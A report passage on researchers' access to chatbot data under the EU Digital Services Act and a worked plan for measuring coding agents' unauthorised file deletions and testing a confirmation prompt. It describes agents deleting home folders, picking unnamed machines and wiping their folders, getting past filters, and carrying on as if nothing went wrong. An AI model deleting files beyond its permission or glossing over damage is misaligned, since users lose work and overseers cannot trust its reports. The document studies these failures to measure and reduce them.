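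Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two routes to data. One covers data that is already publicly accessible, and is open to non-profit groups as well as universities. Its conditions include independence from commercial interests and adequate data security, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. This route will yield little about a chatbot, because most conversations are private.

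The other route covers non-public data. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, obtain a regulator's approval, and study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to users' mental well-being. They don't have to be based in Europe.

It is unclear whether this route covers ordinary chats. In a statement quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation rests on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but regulators have not settled the point. Nicholas noted in 2024 that Article 40 may also not cover conversations with a chatbot if they count as private messaging.

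If the woman's chatbot was ChatGPT and it searched the web for advice on sleep, a researcher would have a fairly good argument for including her conversation. If it answered without searching, OpenAI could argue that the conversation falls outside the designation, although the harm would be the same.

The data could be very valuable if regulators take a broad view. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of what researchers can request, including individual users' engagement histories, records of changes to moderation systems, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions of a product to randomly chosen users. A researcher might therefore get causal evidence from an experiment OpenAI had already run. That evidence would cover only the outcomes OpenAI had measured, which might include time spent in the app but not wellbeing.

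Under the regulation, commercial concerns also should not automatically justify a refusal, but they can justify stricter conditions, such as making researchers work in a secure environment. A company can also object that it doesn't have the data, so OpenAI would not have to supply a count of a harm it had never measured.

The process has produced very little so far, with at most one known success in almost a year. Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reports that by May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests for non-public data from large platforms and had received none. Accounts from September conflict. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, was already using this route to study Google's AI-written search answers. But a speaker at a conference 12 days later said that regulators had not approved any requests,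 according to Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

*If at first you don’t succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026) describes one team's rejected application for TikTok data. The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and was rejected on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later. The application failed on five of seven points, although two team members had earlier taken part in a pilot on how the procedure should work. Among other things, the team had not proved that its members qualified as vetted researchers or that they could keep the data secure.

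A request for ChatGPT data would probably also go to the Irish regulator. If the regulator took 80 working days to decide on an application filed in the first week of January 2027, the researchers would have an answer around the end of April. Even if the regulator approved the request, OpenAI could still ask it to amend the request, and the two could go to mediation before the researchers received any data.

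## Combining the forms in one study: a worked plan

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its coding agent deletes users' files without permission, how often this happens, and whether a new confirmation prompt would reduce it. The developer has to combine several forms of usage data to answer all three questions. All numbers about this developer are invented, but numbers credited to a named source are real.

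In July 2026, OpenAI said it had investigated "a handful of reports" that its model GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Most often, the model was running without a sandbox, a barrier that limits which files an agent can reach, and deleted the user's home folder by mistake while trying to set up a temporary folder. OpenAI called such deletions extremely rare but gave no rate, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*.

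The invented agent runs 5 million interactive sessions a month. In 0.20 percent of them, or 10,000 sessions, it deletes something without permission, but the researchers don't know that yet. They plan six steps:

| Step | Question | Least intrusive data that suffice | Go on if | The step has failed if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gather reports | Does it happen? | Reports that users have already sent | Several separate reports include evidence that the agent removed the files | Nobody can tell the agent's deletions from the user's own |
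| 2. Scan cluster summaries | Are there related losses that nobody reports? | Group descriptions and sizes | Step 1 succeeded, whatever the clusters show | The model finds a fault in nearly every session |
| 3. Read transcripts | What exactly counts? | Sessions from users who agreed to share them | Two readers agree on sessions they have not discussed | Readers keep disagreeing, or the definition excludes well-documented losses |
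| 4. Flag sessions and correct the count | How often does it happen? | Yes-or-no flags on a random sample, with people reading a small part of it | The corrected rate is clearly above zero | People reject nearly all the flags they check |
| 5. Check the action logs | Did files disappear, and what did the flags miss? | The number of files lost after each command, without their names | The logs confirm most of the cases that people judged real | Many of those cases have no recorded loss |
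| 6. Randomise the prompt | Does the prompt reduce the losses? | Flags and prompt records for each group | Losses fall by more than chance would explain, so the developer can release the prompt | The prompt often fails to appear |

### From complaints to a definition

In March, the developer receives 120 reports of lost files. Staff merge duplicates and drop cases in which the user had asked for the deletion, which leaves 70 reports. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) used the same steps when collecting 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 25 of the developer's 70 reports, an attached log shows the agent removing the files, which is enough to establish that the agent sometimes deletes files without being asked.

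Next, a model answers a facet question about each of 250,000 sessions: "Did the agent remove anything the user had not asked it to remove?" The model may answer "nothing". In one cluster of 180 sessions, the agent discarded uncommitted changes, which are edits the user had not yet recorded in the project's version history. Hardly any of the 70 reports mention this, perhaps because the file itself is still there. The researchers add these losses to their definition. They would have continued even if no such cluster had appeared, because a missing cluster is weak evidence that a harm is absent.

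Two readers then test a first definition, "The agent deletes a user's file without permission", on transcripts from consenting users. They disagree about whether it covers the engineer who lost his backups. He had asked the agent to free up space, which implies deleting something, and had set it to proceed without asking.

OpenAI met a similar problem before it released GPT-5.6. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes an internal case in which a user approved the removal of three named virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The agent couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and deleted the work folders on them. The user had clearly permitted a deletion, but only of the machines they had named.

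A permissive setting is poor evidence that the user agreed to a deletion. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 public cases in which a coding agent went beyond what the user expected. In 17 of them, the control the user relied on existed, but the user could not see what it covered or which part of the software enforced it. Clicking "yes" isn't much better evidence, because approval prompts usually show a command and not its effects. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a routine-looking prompt to run a setup script, where approving the prompt authorises anything hidden in the script.

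The readers settle on a stricter definition: "The agent removes a file that existed before the session, or discards uncommitted changes to one, and nothing the user wrote named that file or clearly described it. Settings and clicks on approval prompts do not count as permission." Deleting the engineer's backups now counts as a case. The readers' kappa was 0.45 with the first definition and rises to 0.80 with the stricter one on new sessions.

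The rule that a click doesn't count as permission also matters for the trial. Without it, many deletions would count as permitted under the new prompt, and the measured rate would fall even if users lost just as many files. But some people who click "yes" really do agree, so the rule may lead the trial to understate the prompt's benefit.

### Counting sessions and checking the logs

The developer runs a classifier with this definition on a random sample of 500,000 sessions from March. It flags 1,399 of them, or 0.28 percent. In earlier tests, the classifier had a recall of 90 percent and a specificity of 99.9 percent, so the correction formula gives a true rate of 0.20 percent.

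Authorised staff also read 300 of the flagged sessions to avoid relying on those error rates. They see only the user's instructions and the commands around the deletion. They judge 193 to be real cases, which suggests about 900 among all the flagged sessions. They then read 2,000 of the 498,601 unflagged sessions and find no cases. By the rule of three, almost 750 missed cases could remain, so the true rate could be as high as 0.33 percent.

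Action logs can narrow this range only if they record what happened to the files. Searching the logs for the usual delete command would miss many losses, because an agent can also delete files with a Python script or a file-search tool. Researchers also can't rely on the agent's own account, because in 68 percent of the reports where Zhong and colleagues knew how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

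The developer therefore has its software compare the user's files before and after each command, and record how many older files vanished or lost uncommitted changes. It has to switch this on before March, since nobody can reconstruct the record later. This is technically feasible. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that tracks every change an agent's commands make and holds the changes until the user accepts them, with little effect on speed.

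Only 40,000 of the unflagged sessions contain a recorded loss, and in most of those the user had asked for the deletion. Nearly all the missed cases must be among these sessions. Staff read 2,000 of them and find 5 cases, which suggests about 100 among the 40,000. Adding these to the 900 flagged cases gives 1,000 cases in 500,000 sessions, or 0.20 percent, with a plausible range of about 0.18 to 0.23 percent. The range is much narrower than before, although staff read the same number of unflagged sessions.

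The researchers also use the logs to check the readers' judgements. The logs show a loss in 186 of the 193 sessions that the readers judged real. In the other seven, the agent deleted files on a remote server, where the developer's software couldn't detect the deletions. If the logs had shown a loss in only 100 of the 193, the researchers would have had to find out why before using the logs to search for missed cases.

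### When reports rise but the rate stays flat

In April, while the developer is preparing the trial, a newspaper publishes a story about a user whose agent deleted ten years of family photographs. Reports of lost files rise from 70 in March to 350 in April. The number of sessions stays at 5 million and the corrected rate at 0.20 percent.

The simplest explanation is that more of the affected users sent a report. Users reported 0.7 percent of cases in March (70 reports from 10,000 affected sessions) and 3.5 percent in April. Publicity can reach enough people to cause this increase. According to an article listed in the AI Incident Database, one user's post about GPT-5.6 deleting his files had 4.5 million views.

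The developer should check this explanation before accepting it, because the flat rate could be wrong. Staff first sort the 350 reports by when the deletion happened. 140 describe deletions from before April, which leaves 210, still three times March's total.

The researchers then ask the people who sent reports for permission to run the classifier on their sessions. It flags 88 of 100 confirmed cases, close to its usual recall of 90 percent. If it had flagged only 40, that would probably have meant the agent had started deleting files in a way the classifier misses. The researchers would have had to improve the classifier and recount both months.

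Staff also check which products the reports are about. The sample covers only interactive sessions, so a rise among customers who run the agent from scripts would not change the measured rate.

Even if all these checks support the flat rate, the reports may reveal a new fault too rare to change it noticeably. Suppose an update causes the agent to wipe the home folder in one session in 100,000, or 50 sessions a month. That would raise the rate from 0.200 to 0.201 percent, far too little to detect. If 40 of April's reports describe a wiped home folder and none of March's did, the developer should fix the fault immediately. Reports are a better guide than the session rate to a rare, severe fault like the one in GPT-5.6, though the session rate better measures how common deletions are overall.

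### Testing the confirmation prompt

The new prompt appears when the agent is about to remove an older file or discard uncommitted changes. It names the files and asks the user to confirm. In May, the developer randomly assigns 20,000 users to the new prompt and 20,000 to the old version. Each user has about 20 sessions, so each group has about 400,000 sessions. Detecting a fall from 0.20 to 0.15 percent would take about 110,000 sessions per group in the simplest case, but the developer needs more because the classifier makes mistakes and one user's sessions resemble each other.

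Before running the classifier, the researchers remove the new prompt and the user's click from the transcripts. Otherwise, the classifier might treat a click as permission and flag fewer sessions in the new group for that reason alone. It flags 1,119 sessions in the old group and 939 in the new one, and the corrected rates are 0.20 and 0.15 percent. The prompt therefore seems to prevent about a quarter of the losses, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.08 percentage points.

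The researchers also have to check that the prompt appeared when it should have. In one of Yan's cases, a developer using Google's coding agent Gemini CLI had written rules against dangerous commands, and the software listed 14 of them as active. The agent still deleted a branch, a separate line of work on the code, because the software did not apply the rules to commands of that type. If the trial's logs showed that the new prompt appeared before only half of the removals, the researchers could learn little from the result about how well a working prompt protects people.

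A prompt that appears too often can also lead users to turn off approvals. Automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. The trial therefore compares everyone assigned to each group, including people who later turn approvals off. Suppose 9 percent of the old group and 14 percent of the new group turn them off. The prompt may still reduce deletions overall, but more users would be letting the agent run other risky commands unchecked, such as ones that expose passwords. The developer should measure those harms too before releasing the prompt to everyone.

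### The same plan without the developer's help

An outside team could still show that coding agents delete files without permission and explain how this happens, but it could not establish how often these deletions happen among all of the agent's users or how much the new prompt reduces them.

Public bug reports would be enough for the first step, though finding good ones takes a lot of work. Yan retrieved 1,161 reports about three coding agents, screened about a hundred and reconstructed 30 cases. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), which began with 16,586 reports, notes that users often leave out the exact prompt they gave the agent. Without that prompt, researchers can't apply a definition that depends on what the user wrote.

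The team would have no cluster summaries, but it could group the public reports by cause. Zhong and colleagues found that failures in the software around the model, such as filters that the agent could get past, contributed to 218 of their 290 reports. The model's own mistakes contributed to 168, and many reports involved both. For products with public code, researchers can sometimes confirm the cause by reading the source code and later fixes, as Yan did. This is good evidence about how deletions happen, but a cause's share of the reports may differ from its share of all deletions.

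To write the definition, the team could use coding sessions that developers have published. Tang and colleagues developed their categories this way, with two researchers labeling 100 cases separately and then revising the categories over three rounds. Most of the 11 cases they rated hard to reverse involved an agent exceeding its explicit authority, for example by rewriting a project's history and deleting uncommitted work.

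The team could also run a classifier on published sessions and correct the count. Suppose this finds unauthorised deletions in 0.35 percent of 20,000 sessions. That rate would describe only people who publish their sessions. Tang and colleagues warn that these people tend to be early adopters, and that private projects and companies' internal work are underrepresented. If the rate was higher than the agent's overall rate, the team couldn't tell whether this was because published sessions are riskier or because the agent behaves differently for these users. The team also couldn't check a developer's statement that deletions are extremely rare.

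Volunteers could install software such as YoloFS, which is free to download, to record what happens to their files. This would confirm individual deletions, but a trial of the prompt would need far more than 500 volunteers. If 500 people were split into two equal groups and each ran 20 sessions, each group would have 5,000 sessions. The team would expect about 10 cases without the prompt and 7 or 8 with it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

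Staged tasks need fewer sessions because researchers can make deletions likely. Zhong and colleagues gave agents 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. Agents using YoloFS noticed and undid the damage in 8 of them. That shows the safeguard can work, but not how many losses it would prevent in ordinary use.

The team might instead compare public reports before and after a developer fixes a fault. OpenAI patched the fault in GPT-5.6 in August 2026, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026). But reports would probably have fallen by then even without the patch, as the publicity from July faded.
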